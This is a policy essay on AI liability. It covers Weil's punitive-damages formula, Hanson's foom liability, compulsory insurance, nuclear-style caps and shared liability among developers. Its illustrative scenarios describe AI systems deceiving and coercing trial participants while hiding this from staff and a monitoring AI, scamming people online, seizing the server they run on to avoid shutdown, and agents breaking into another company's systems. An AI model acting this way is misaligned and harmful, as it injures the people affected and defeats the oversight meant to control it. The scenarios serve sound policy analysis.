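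In Weil's usual example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky new drug. The system can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part and hides this from the staff and from a simpler AI system that monitors it. Some participants fall seriously ill and sue. Weil thinks the company was lucky, because it had deployed a system that would deceive people to reach a goal, and it probably couldn't have been confident that the goal would be so modest.

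Weil supposes that 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe, which would do $1 trillion of harm on average. The expected harm from that catastrophe is $2 billion. Divided equally, that gives each participant $20 million in punitive damages, 200 times their compensation. The punitive award is proportional to the probability of catastrophe.

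| Chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe | Total punitive damages | Per participant | Multiple of compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | $200 million | $2 million | 20 |
| 0.2% | $2 billion | $20 million | 200 |
| 2% | $20 billion | $200 million | 2,000 |

A developer that expects such an award has a reason to reduce the risk before deploying the system. If more testing cut the chance of catastrophe from 0.2% to 0.1%, the developer's expected punitive damages would fall by up to $1 billion.

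### How the formula divides the money

Real victims would not all have identical injuries, so Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

| Term | Meaning | In the clinical trial |
|---|---|---|
| S | Punitive damages for one plaintiff | $20 million |
| N | Expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate | $2 billion |
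| CP | That plaintiff's compensatory damages | $100,000 |
| CT | All the compensable harm expected from the system | $10 million |
| EP | How much the catastrophic risk falls when the developer guards against this plaintiff's injury | Same for everyone |
| EA | The average of that figure across all compensable injuries | Same as EP |

EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how strongly one quantity responds to another. If precautions that halve a plaintiff's expected harm also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2.

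Suppose that only 50 of the participants fell ill because the system had deceived them. The other 50 volunteered freely but received the wrong dose because the system made an arithmetical mistake. Better arithmetic would do little to prevent a catastrophe, so EP might be 0.2 for this group and 0.8 for the people the system deceived, which makes the average, EA, 0.5. The relative elasticity (EP divided by EA) is then 0.4 for the dosing errors and 1.6 for the deceptions, so each participant given the wrong dose receives $8 million and each one deceived receives $32 million. The total is still $2 billion, but an injury caused by deception now costs the company four times as much as one caused by a dosing error, which gives the company a reason to work hardest on the failure most closely connected to a catastrophe.

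### What the developer expects to pay

Weil wants developers to expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause. Whether his proposal achieves this depends on how a jury calculates CT, which he defines as the compensable harm expected from the system. He suggests, however, that a jury could simply count the harm already done, since the company would presumably withdraw the system once it had failed.

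The two figures can be very different. Suppose the trial had only a one-in-ten chance of going wrong. A $2 billion award when it does would cost the developer $200 million on average, for a $2 billion risk. Using the expected harm corrects this by lowering CT from $10 million to $1 million, which raises each participant's punitive damages to $200 million and the total to $20 billion. The developer pays that one time in ten, or $2 billion on average.

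The correction can make the award too large to collect, which is the problem punitive damages were meant to solve. An award of $20 billion is twice the largest insurance policy Weil describes, and a developer with only $10 billion to lose would not pay the rest. The method charges that developer the full amount for a $2 billion risk only if the chance of a smaller accident leading to a lawsuit is at least one in five. Weil told Filan that if a system had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the award for a near miss would be too big to collect.

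### Hanson's fixed formula

The economist Robin Hanson had proposed something similar in *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is slang for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson is less worried about this than some people are, but he reasons that such a specific chain of events should have many near misses for every complete disaster. He would combine strict liability and compulsory insurance with damages set by a formula:

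D = (M + H) × F^N

D is the total the owner owes and H is the harm to the victims. Legislators would choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N, which is different from Weil's N, counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm: the system was improving itself, acted as an agent, could do a wide range of tasks, deceived people intentionally, had a negligent owner, changed its values greatly, fought its owner for control, or stole other people's property.

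With M at $10 million and F at 10, the company would owe $2 billion for the clinical trial if the jury counted two conditions, agency and deception, which is roughly Weil's figure. If the jury also decided that the system could do a wide range of tasks, the company would owe $20 billion. Because M is greater than zero, the owner of a system that met several conditions would owe a great deal even if the system hurt almost nobody.

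Hanson wanted a policy that people could accept without agreeing on the risk. If foom is unlikely, few accidents should meet many of the conditions, and the rule would cost little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI will probably kill everyone, said he could see the rule "actually helping" if every country enforced it. A reply on LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, describes first reading the plan as a near-total ban on artificial general intelligence, then coming to see it as a modest improvement on any likely pause or ban.

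Weil objects that the formula is fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions equal weight. Many of them are also matters of degree, so a jury would still have to decide whether a system that is "sorta kinda self-improving" counts. He thinks the formula would limit juries' discretion less than Hanson hopes and would match the actual risk only loosely.

Hanson's rule also requires some estimate of the risk. If legislators set F at 2 instead of 10, the same trial would cost $80 million, and their choice depends largely on how dangerous they think near misses are. But they would make that choice once, in advance, so a developer could roughly calculate its liability before deploying anything. Weil accepts that a legislature could write a formula into law if the inputs were easy enough to estimate. He doesn't think anyone has a good enough formula yet, and he considers judges unlikely to impose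 one.

Hanson would send the excess to a much more diffuse recipient than the victims, and Weil has suggested that plaintiffs need not receive all the punitive damages. Some states already take a share of punitive awards, including Indiana, which takes 75%. Diverting the money would reduce the temptation to exaggerate a $100,000 injury in the hope of collecting $20 million, but it would also give victims less reason to sue.

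### Asking a jury for the probability

Juries already put figures on pain, and Weil argues that their estimates of catastrophic risk don't need to be precise either. In his view, the estimates only need to avoid being systematically too high or too low, because a developer decides how careful to be based on the award it expects on average.

That argument weakens as awards approach the limit of what the company can pay. Suppose the right figure is $8 billion and juries are equally likely to choose $2 billion or $14 billion. The average award is correct, but a company that can pay at most $10 billion pays either $2 billion or $10 billion, which averages $6 billion. The average payment falls short because the company cannot pay all of an award that is too high but keeps the full benefit of one that is too low.

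The jury would ask what risk of catastrophe a reasonable person with the developer's information would have seen in this system when the developer trained or deployed it. It would not have to estimate the risk from AI in general. Weil suggests that testing organisations such as METR and Apollo Research could help by studying particular routes to catastrophe. Some tests would estimate the chance that the system could follow a route, and others the chance that it would if it could. If those chances were 2% and 10%, the route would contribute a 0.2% chance of catastrophe. Adding up the chances for each route would give a minimum for N, since testers would not think of every route.

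Much of N could still come from the least certain estimate. Weil gives Filan the example of a system with a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1-in-1,000,000 chance of killing everyone. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second about $80 billion. Almost the whole award would depend on the second probability, which no test can measure directly. Compensatory damages for a sudden extinction would in theory be zero, because wrongful-death awards generally leave out the value of a life to the person who died, and no relatives would be left to grieve or lose income. Weil doesn't expect courts to take this literally, but he would amend the wrongful-death statutes.

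Jurors might also overestimate a risk after seeing an accident. This hindsight bias would matter more to Weil than random error because it pushes awards in one direction. Reid Hastie and Kip Viscusi argued that it makes juries likely to set punitive damages badly. In *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, Lempert replied that their social-science case for change had failed. Weil would let experts use the accident to choose which dangers to study, but not to change their estimate of how likely those dangers were at deployment. Jurors may find this difficult because the accident is legitimate evidence about what the developer should have known, and they would have to separate that evidence from their knowledge of how things turned out.

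Cass Sunstein, Daniel Kahneman and David Schkade also questioned the economic approach to punitive damages in *Assessing Punitive Damages*, using experiments with potential jurors. They found that people largely agree about how outrageous a company's conduct was but choose very different sums to punish it. A formula might reduce that variation by giving jurors a calculation to follow. In 2008, when the US Supreme Court cut the punitive damages for the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, it declined to rely on this line of research because Exxon had helped to pay for it.

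In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) expects courts' estimates of catastrophic risk to be improvised and highly variable, and to miss much of what experts know. He also doubts that developers would learn from punitive damages what to fix, and suggests that they might consider a strong legal team a more reliable investment than safety. Trout, then an independent researcher, proposes that the government instead insure developers for a fee based on surveys of experts.

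Ramakrishnan worries that liability in general gives developers a reason to avoid learning about their own systems, and Weil's formula gives them another. An internal report that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% would be the participants' best evidence for a $2 billion award. Weil's definition of N partly addresses this problem, because it includes information that the developer reasonably should have had. But a plaintiff could prove what a company's report contained much more easily than what a report it never commissioned would have found.

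### Punishing a company that was careful

Without malice, punitive damages require recklessness, which Weil describes as something like gross negligence. A jury might find recklessness in a company that knew its agents were escaping and kept the test running, but it would rarely find it in a company that took every known precaution. Weil most wants strict liability for the second kind of company.

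Weil replies that the requirement doesn't fit the purpose of deterrence. He relies partly on an article by Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, the economist behind the theory of judgment-proof parties. They argued that damages should make up for the chance that an injurer escapes liability. If a company pays for only one in four of the injuries it causes, the court should multiply the damages by four, whether or not the company was malicious. A catastrophe that destroys the courts is an extreme case of escaping liability. Filan noticed that the article disclosed corporate funding, which he thought came from ExxonMobil.

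Others think punitive damages express society's disapproval, and on that view it makes little sense to impose $2 billion in punitive damages on a company that did nothing blameworthy. Weil compares his approach to criminal law, which punishes attempted murder more severely than an assault that causes the same injuries. The comparison helps explain why a near miss might deserve a heavier penalty, but attempted murder requires intent to kill, and a careful developer has no comparable intent.

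Weil doesn't expect courts to drop the requirement, because they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell, who he notes are much more prestigious than he is. A change would also be hard to confine to AI, although he thinks the wider effects might be small because regulation already displaces tort claims in many other fields with catastrophic risks. A state legislature could change the rule by statute, but even California's SB 1047, whose sponsors worried about AI catastrophes, kept the state's existing test for punitive damages. Weil acknowledges that legislatures almost always restrict liability when they reform tort law, but he thinks his plan could look moderate if they were also considering a ban or a pause. In early 2026, Harvard College (2026) announced a talk by him on his liability proposals.

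### The constitutional limit

The due process clause of the US Constitution could defeat the plan even if a state removed the malice requirement. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor discovered that his new car had been damaged and repainted before he bought it. The jury put his loss at $4,000, and Alabama's Supreme Court approved $2 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court found this grossly excessive after considering how reprehensible the conduct was, the ratio between the award and the harm, and the legal penalties for similar conduct.

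In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected an award of $145 million in punitive damages, on top of $1 million in compensation, to a Utah couple whose insurer had refused to settle a claim against them. The Court said that few awards with a ratio of punitive to compensatory damages above single digits would satisfy due process. Utah's Supreme Court then reduced the punitive damages to about $9 million.

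In Weil's clinical trial example, the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages is 200 to 1. If the ratio were capped at 9 to 1, each participant could receive at most $900,000 in punitive damages. The total would be $90 million, or 4.5% of the expected cost of the catastrophe. Punitive damages within that cap could cover the full expected cost only if the chance of the $1 trillion disaster were no more than 0.009%.

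Weil notes that some precedents support much higher ratios. The most helpful may be *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), in which the Supreme Court let stand $10 million in punitive damages for a loss of $19,000. The lead opinion considered the harm the company's scheme would have done had it succeeded. It gave the example of a man who fires wildly into a crowd and, by luck, breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. Compensation of $10 would be too little to deter him, and this reasoning is very close to Weil's.

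*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) limits that argument. A smoker's widow had won $79.5 million in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harming people outside the lawsuit. The Court also explained that the potential harm it had considered in earlier cases was harm to the plaintiff. In the clinical trial, nearly all of the $2 billion represents harm to strangers. Jurors may consider danger to strangers when judging how reprehensible the conduct was, but Weil's formula converts that danger into a dollar amount.

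Weil points out that due process is partly about fair notice, and a company can hardly claim surprise if a statute requires it to pay for uninsurable risk. The Supreme Court has also been more tolerant of sums that legislatures fix in advance. In 1919 it upheld a $75 award, over 100 times the loss, to a passenger whom a railway had overcharged by 66 cents, because a state statute allowed it. That precedent may help Hanson's formula more than Weil's, since a legislature could specify F and M but would have to leave N in Weil's formula to the jury. A statute might not remove the objection about harm to strangers.

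Some states also restrict punitive damages. Virginia caps them at $350,000, less than a fiftieth of what one participant would receive in Weil's example, and Nebraska doesn't allow them at all.

### Catastrophes without a warning shot

Punitive damages can charge a developer for the risk of a catastrophe only if a smaller accident happens first and someone sues over it. Weil calls these accidents warning shots, and concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his method would not work for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce them. A developer creating such a risk would expect no punitive damages and would not pay the full cost of the catastrophe.

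He told Filan that there don't have to be many warning shots. If a legislature has set the rule in advance, developers only need to expect that a dangerous system would probably cause a smaller accident first. In the best case, they would take enough care to avoid any award. Filan replied that ten cases would be better than one, because averaging across juries would make awards more predictable.

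Besides the clinical trial, Weil imagines a system that scams people online to gather resources and takes over the server it runs on before its owners shut it down. It may have had dangerous ambitions without the ability to achieve them, or been capable enough and failed by chance. Filan worries about systems that are either harmless or skilled enough to get away with causing harm. Weil answers that developers can't be sure which kind they have built, and that a slightly different version of a dangerous system might well have revealed itself. Still, he calls the number and type of warning shots "a real uncertainty about the world" and says other policies would be necessary if warning shots proved rare.

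Punitive damages also require a plaintiff who has suffered damages and chooses to sue. The break-in at Hugging Face looks like a warning shot, but Hugging Face decided not to sue. If it had, a jury using Weil's formula would have asked how likely OpenAI's agents had been to do something far worse. OpenAI could have argued that the agents were only looking for answers to a test. Weil accepts that a company might owe little if it could show it had been very confident that its system's goals were narrow, but he doubts that most developers could show this.

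Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, also covers near misses, proposing strict but limited liability for events that "cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses". That would make it easier to sue after a near miss, without asking the jury to put a dollar figure on a disaster that didn't happen.

### Preventing the accident without removing the danger

Filan and Weil also discussed a risk that developers would eliminate the small accidents and leave the large danger in place. For example, the company in the clinical trial could bar its system from recruiting patients without addressing the system's tendency to deceive.

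Up to a point, the formula discourages companies from trying to reduce punitive damages by preventing small accidents while leaving the risk of catastrophe in place. If the company's restrictions cut the number of injured participants from 100 to 50, compensable harm falls by half, but each remaining plaintiff's share of it doubles. Each receives $40 million, and the company still owes $2 billion in punitive damages. As long as someone is injured, only a reduction in N lowers the total. But if the company prevents every compensable injury, it owes nothing, so stopping the last small accident could save it $2 billion even if the chance of catastrophe has not changed. Weil sees no strong reason to expect the cheapest ways of preventing small accidents to leave the larger risk in place, but he lists this among the possible failures of his approach.

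In *Product Safety in the Age of AI*, the economists Chen and Hua (2024) model products such as self-driving vehicles, which can injure third parties in ordinary accidents and may also create an extreme risk too large for full liability to be practical. They find that making the company pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can stop it from giving the product too much autonomy, and that this can leave society better off even if the company does less research as a result.

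This supports Weil's general idea, since the extra charge on small accidents replaces damages that nobody could pay after a disaster. Chen and Hua find that a well-designed liability rule can produce the right amount of both research and autonomy if the research reduces AI's general risk, but can't achieve full efficiency if the research targets the extreme risk.

Suppose an autonomous product causes $2 million of ordinary harm a year and $8 million of expected harm from an extreme disaster. Charging the company five times the ordinary harm makes it pay $10 million, which is the correct total. Now suppose that $3 million of research would reduce the expected harm from the disaster to $2 million but leave the ordinary harm unchanged. The research would prevent $6 million of expected harm, but the company would still pay $10 million, so the research would save it nothing.

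Weil's formula could reward that research by lowering N from $8 million to $2 million and the company's total bill from $10 million to $4 million. That depends on a jury recognising the improvement and on near misses being frequent enough for cases to reach court. In a later version of their paper for *The Economic Journal*, Chen and Hua add that regulations limiting extreme risk can perform better than liability when research is aimed at that risk.

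## Requiring insurance, and deciding who pays above its limit

Compulsory insurance would cost a developer money every year, whereas punitive damages cost it nothing until after an accident and a lawsuit. Insurance would also provide money for the victims of an accident. In his reply to van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, Weil proposes that legislators require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models become more dangerous. Insurers will cover harm only up to a limit, so a legislature would also have to decide who pays for the rest.

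### How the rule would work

Weil doesn't set out the details, but a simple version might work like this. A state requires $500 million of cover for every frontier model, and $10 billion for a model that could help a novice make a pathogen. The developer pays outside testers to find out which requirement applies to its new model, and shows the results to an insurer. The insurer quotes a price, asks for stronger safeguards first, or refuses. A developer that can't buy a policy may ask its investors for enough extra capital to cover the loss itself. If they also refuse, it can't release the model.

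Requiring insurance gives a say to insurers, who have less reason than developers to be optimistic. An insurer earns the same premium however well the model sells, and has to pay if the model causes an accident. Weil was responding to the worry that some developers would misjudge the risk and carry on despite the threat of liability. Trout describes this as a form of winner's curse, because the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the danger.

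Weil's rule takes effect when a developer deploys a model, so it might not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during internal testing. A legislature could close this gap by requiring insurance before training or internal use.

### What insurers sell now

Weil's figure of about $10 billion for the largest policies is a fair guide to how much coverage insurers will sell one company. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the largest single policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear plants, in the low billions. A company might reach $20 billion at most by combining several policies. The $1 trillion threshold in Weil's own paper is close to the $1.1 trillion of spare capital that backed all US property and casualty policies in 2023, including those on cars and houses.

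AI developers can't buy anything close to $20 billion of cover for a catastrophe. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few large ones might sell a few hundred million dollars' worth, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the limit. He expects no insurer to sell much more than $500 million. That much cover would be just enough for the $400 million of harm in the hypothetical station poisoning.

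Developers have ordinary business policies, which cover professional errors, injuries to the public and, in some cases, cyberattacks. Insurers wrote most of these policies without AI in mind. Brokers generally expect these policies to pay for the AI accidents seen so far, such as false answers from chatbots, partly because courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favour. Insurers are therefore adding AI exclusions, which became more common during 2025, and Verisk, which drafts standard policy terms for US insurers, prepared exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. Most policies already excluded the most likely catastrophes, including war-like acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

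Other insurers have begun to sell cover designed for AI. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) reports that major insurers are piloting policies for losses caused by chatbots that make things up. Such losses suit insurers because the victim and the cost are easy to identify. The leading developers seem to have little cover for anything larger. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had bought up to $300 million of insurance for new AI risks, which would not be enough to cover the station poisoning, and one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower.

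### The price of a $10 billion policy

Suppose an insurer believes that a model has a 0.1% chance each year of causing an accident that uses up a $10 billion policy. Ignoring smaller accidents, the expected cost is $10 million a year. The insurer adds a loading to cover its expenses, its profit and the cost of keeping money available to pay a claim.

For a rare disaster, the loading can be far larger than the expected cost. If the insurer set aside the full $10 billion and its investors wanted an extra 5% a year for leaving it there, capital alone would add $500 million to the loading. At the rates Trout heard, the policy would cost between $600 million and $1 billion, which is 60 to 100 times the expected cost. An insurer that doubts its own estimate of 0.1% will also charge for that doubt.

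Insurers can usually keep less capital by selling many policies whose losses are unrelated. This is difficult with AI. Suppose one insurer sells the same $10 billion policy to five developers and expects to pay a total of $50 million a year in claims. If the developers' accidents are independent, the chance of two in the same year is about 1 in 100,000. If all five models share a weakness that makes them fail together, the insurer has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of owing $50 billion.

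Nuclear insurance shows how far the price of AI catastrophe cover might fall as insurers learn more. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, the average premium for $500 million of cover at a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, or 0.22% of the limit. The same cover for an AI catastrophe would cost $30 million to $50 million at the rates Trout heard.

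### Whether insurers make their clients safer

Insurance can make a developer less careful by protecting it from the consequences of an accident. Even a high premium doesn't prevent this moral hazard if the insurer charges the same whether or not the developer improves its safeguards. Trout's 2025 article mainly examines when insurers do enough to outweigh the hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which might gain from compulsory cover but didn't fund the article.

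His best example is nuclear power. American Nuclear Insurers, the only insurer that sells liability cover to US plants, employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants regularly and adds surcharges based on what it finds. Its ratings correlate with the regulator's own safety reports. A 1981 study calculated from the premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the leading government report had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Some of the difference may come from the loading, which raises any probability calculated from a premium.

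Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed on whether coverage makes people more careful. Insurance against large pollution accidents, such as leaks from storage tanks, appears to make companies more careful, but insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes has the opposite effect. In one US study, drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them became 30% safer, but Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found strong evidence of moral hazard in car insurance.

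The critics Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff draw lessons for AI from cyber insurance. As Trout reports their argument, cyber insurers have struggled to tell which clients have good security, and base premiums largely on a company's size and industry. Insurers also help clients avoid liability instead of preventing harm, for example by hiring lawyers who keep damaging findings from coming out. If AI insurers did the same, plaintiffs would lose some of their best evidence.

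Trout accepts that pricing one developer's risk will be hard, but argues that a crude premium based on a company's size would still discourage it from deploying models too widely. He adds that insurers can refuse cover to clients without basic safeguards; cyber insurers often require a second proof of identity at login. This reply is reasonable for known precautions, but does less to answer Weil's concern about precautions nobody has invented yet.

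Insurers have also missed some dangers. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, US insurers usually included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and the price O'Hare Airport in Chicago paid for each dollar of cover then rose more than 275-fold. Life insurers, who had planned for epidemics, coped fairly well with COVID-19, but business interruption insurers lost heavily because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price risks fairly well once they have recognised them, even with little data. Insurers have recognised some AI risks, such as help with pathogens, but might never think to ask about others.

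The liability rule also affects what an insurer would pay for. Under negligence, an insurer that covers every developer could keep its costs down by letting the industry's customary precautions stay weak. It would help the worst developers catch up but might not want to fund research that raised the standard for all of them. Weil says strict liability gives developers a reason to fund such research, and it would give the insurer the same reason.

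### A narrow requirement or a broad one

These findings led Trout to compare two ways of writing the law. In the version he thinks would fail, many AI companies must carry about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, and insurers are allowed to exclude some harms from it. Several insurers would compete for the business, offer small policies and learn about the risk from claims as they came in. They would exclude catastrophes, and companies like Google would insure themselves through captives, insurance companies they own.

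The version he prefers applies only to a few frontier developers and a short list of catastrophes. Each developer would have to carry at least $2 billion of insurance, with no exclusions for the listed events, from an insurer that has a strong credit rating and that the developer doesn't own. Premiums of 6% to 10% of the limit would cost each developer $120 million to $200 million a year.

Nobody currently sells such a policy, so a legislature that passed only this rule could stop frontier development. Trout suggests that developers could form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators did for damage to their own sites. If they didn't, the government could make insurers pool their money in a joint underwriting association. He prefers a mutual because its members would profit from one another's safety. Members of the nuclear mutual must also join the Institute of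 Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants. The institute once sent a utility's board and the regulator a record of warnings that managers had ignored, and the chief executive lost his job.

Weil would let a developer replace insurance with enough capital of its own, which is much the same thing that Trout's ban on captive insurers is meant to prevent. Weil's exception makes sense if the aim is to make sure that victims are paid, because a developer with $10 billion set aside can pay as well as an insurer can. But if the aim is to have an outsider check the developer's judgement, the exception removes that check for the richest companies, which are likely to have the most capable models.

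Trout now thinks the second aim is more important. In 2024 he treated developers' inability to pay as the main problem. In the 2025 article he found that a $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon but probably would bankrupt several start-ups. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion. Its valuation has more than doubled since, but a catastrophe might scare away the investors whose money it would need. Trout puts more weight on the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, which he says distort decisions even at companies that could pay. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if the law made their companies keep $20 billion in cash.

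### Above the limit

Some disasters cost far more than even the $20 billion that Trout thinks one company might assemble. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites estimates of $125 billion for the damage from Hurricane Katrina and $16 trillion for the cost of the COVID-19 pandemic to the United States.

Suppose an AI accident does $100 billion of harm. The developer has $20 billion of assets and a $2 billion insurance policy, and there are five other frontier developers. The table shows who pays under four rules. The calculations use a cap of $16 billion for the nuclear rule, close to the current US figure, and have the developers share the amount above the policy equally.

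| Rule | Developer and its insurer | Other developers | State | Left to the victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $22 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $78 billion |
| Nuclear model | $4 billion | $12 billion | Whatever Congress decides | Up to $84 billion |
| State insurer | $2 billion | Nothing | $98 billion | Nothing |
| Shared residual liability | $22 billion | $78 billion, if they can pay | Nothing | Nothing, if they can pay |

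### The nuclear model

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when utilities would not build nuclear plants without affordable insurance. The act directs claims to the plant's operator and caps what the industry has to pay. The U.S. Code (2018) requires operators of large reactors to carry as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell and to join a plan under which they all contribute after a serious accident.

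| Source of money | Most it pays |
|---|---|
| Private insurance for the site | $500 million |
| Payments from the owners of 95 reactors, up to about $158 million for each | About $15 billion |
| A 5% surcharge on those payments | About $750 million |
| Congress | No fixed amount |

The first three add up to a little over $16 billion, and the American Nuclear Society gives about $16.1 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2025) describes the payments from other reactors as self-insurance by the industry. The owners make these payments only if claims from an accident exceed $500 million, which has never happened in the United States. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million, including living expenses for families who left their homes.

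An AI version would need much larger payments from each developer, because there are so few frontier developers. Six of them would have to contribute $2.5 billion each to raise the same $15 billion. The rule requiring companies to buy as much coverage as insurers will sell could still be useful. It would set the requirement at perhaps $500 million today and raise it as the market grew, so a lack of available coverage would not stop development.

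Trout's 2024 paper adapts the liability rules for nuclear power to AI catastrophes. Developers would be strictly and exclusively liable, up to a cap. Exclusive liability means that victims could not sue the companies that use a model, which reduces legal costs but also gives those companies less reason to use it carefully. Trout would set the cap well above what developers could pay, but thinks a cap much above $200 billion would make them build less without making them build more safely. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) also presents civil nuclear power as the closest parallel to frontier AI, but notes that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear.

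Weil rejects the nuclear model because it leaves the public to bear the largest losses, and he wants developers to bear them, directly or through insurers. The liability cap does less harm for nuclear plants because engineers know how to make them safe and a regulator can require it, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. Weil thinks the nuclear model makes sense only for a legislature that mainly wants to compensate victims. He says the rules that came with it have almost entirely stifled nuclear power since Congress strengthened them in 1974.

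The strength of his objection depends on how the cap compares with the developer's wealth. A $200 billion cap changes nothing for a company with $20 billion, which can't lose more than that. A $16 billion cap would protect a company with $300 billion from most of what it might otherwise owe, removing most of its financial reason to prevent the largest accidents.

### A state insurer

Governments already act as insurers of last resort, because they can't credibly promise to abandon victims or let a major industry collapse. In Europe, the Paris Convention on nuclear liability formalizes part of this role. According to Tran, the operator covers the first €700 million, its government the next €500 million, and the member countries together a further €300 million. Tran asks whether governments can justify doing the same for AI companies, whose products may not benefit the public as clearly as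 vaccines do.

In his other 2024 paper, Trout proposes that governments charge for this protection. Any developer training a model above a set size would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each type of disaster would do, and experts would estimate its probability in a regular survey. For a 0.2% chance of a disaster that would do $1 trillion in harm, the fee would be $2 billion. That equals the punitive damages in Weil's clinical trial example, but the developer would pay before training the model, and nobody would have to be injured first.

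Experts would earn money for their survey answers through a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. If 30% of them chose 0.2%, but the experts had predicted on average that only 15% would, everyone who chose it would earn a bonus because the answer was more common than predicted. People tend to think their own opinion is more widespread than others think it is, so each expert can expect to score best by answering honestly.

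Trout would survey developers too. Because they want low fees, he would ignore a developer's own estimate when setting its fee, fine developers that colluded, and make sure most respondents were independent. Part of the money would fund safety research, with larger subsidies for projects that several developers chose to support. Under the formula he recommends, a project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no subsidy, while a project that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets a $12 million subsidy.

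Trout criticises the fees that the US government once charged nuclear plants for similar protection, because they depended only on a plant's power output. An operator could lower them by building a smaller plant but not by running it more safely. His own fee has the same weakness if it depends only on the computing power used in training. He mentions individual fees, but the experts would then need to know how safe each developer's methods were. Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work because, unlike with a ton of carbon dioxide, nobody can measure how much one decision adds to the risk. The scoring method rewards experts for giving honest estimates, but those estimates can still be wrong about a disaster that has never happened.

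### Making the other developers pay

Friedman, a law student who was a summer fellow at LawAI, proposes that when a frontier developer can't pay in full for a catastrophe, its competitors should pay the remainder. Each competitor's share would depend on how risky it is, according to a formula using computing power, model size and AI revenue. In the $100 billion accident, five competitors of equal risk would owe $15.6 billion each. US states use a similar arrangement to protect policyholders when an insurance company fails.

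The nuclear industry's shared payments are a precedent for Friedman's proposal, but every reactor owes the same capped amount. Friedman would reduce a developer's share as it became safer, and he sets no cap. He thinks this would lead developers to watch one another, share safety tools and agree on common standards and audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary. They might also form a mutual insurer to cover what they could owe.

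Developers could take more risk if they knew competitors would pay. Friedman's main answer is to make competitors pay only after the responsible company has run out of money, so that it still loses everything. He would allow exceptions, for example if that company were close to a major safety breakthrough, but every exception would make the threat of ruin less certain. He also argues that competitors would have a stronger reason than the public to object to reckless behaviour, because they would know more about it and be paying for it.

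Knowing more may not be enough to make developers police one another. Competitors guard their research, so a developer might learn of a danger at another company only after an accident. It might also choose to hope that no accident happens, because demanding that a competitor slow down could invite the same demand in return. A catastrophe large enough to bankrupt one developer could scare investors away from all of them just when they had to pay for the damage.

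The scheme would also depend on ordinary liability law working, because competitors would owe nothing until a court had found the responsible developer liable. If plaintiffs rarely won, developers would have little reason to watch one another.

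## Deciding how much to leave to lawsuits and how much to regulation

Compulsory insurance and shared payment both depend on victims winning in court. A government can also regulate developers before anyone is hurt, through safety standards, licences, audits or duties to report. Lawyers call such rules ex ante and lawsuits ex post. Most dangerous industries in the United States face both, so a legislature mainly has to decide how much to rely on each.

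### Shavell's test

Economists usually make this choice with the framework in Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). It compares liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands its activity better than officials do, as frontier developers clearly do. Ramakrishnan adds that many of the independent experts who test models for dangerous capabilities used to work for the developers, may still own shares in them and need their goodwill to get access to the models. A regulator would have to hire from the same small group. Knowledge of weapons is a partial exception, because government scientists may know better than any AI company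 which steps in making a pathogen most amateurs fail at.

Companies' limited ability to pay for the harm they cause is a reason to regulate. A developer with only $10 billion to lose may skip a $2 million precaution against a $50 billion accident, but a regulator who knows about the precaution can require it.

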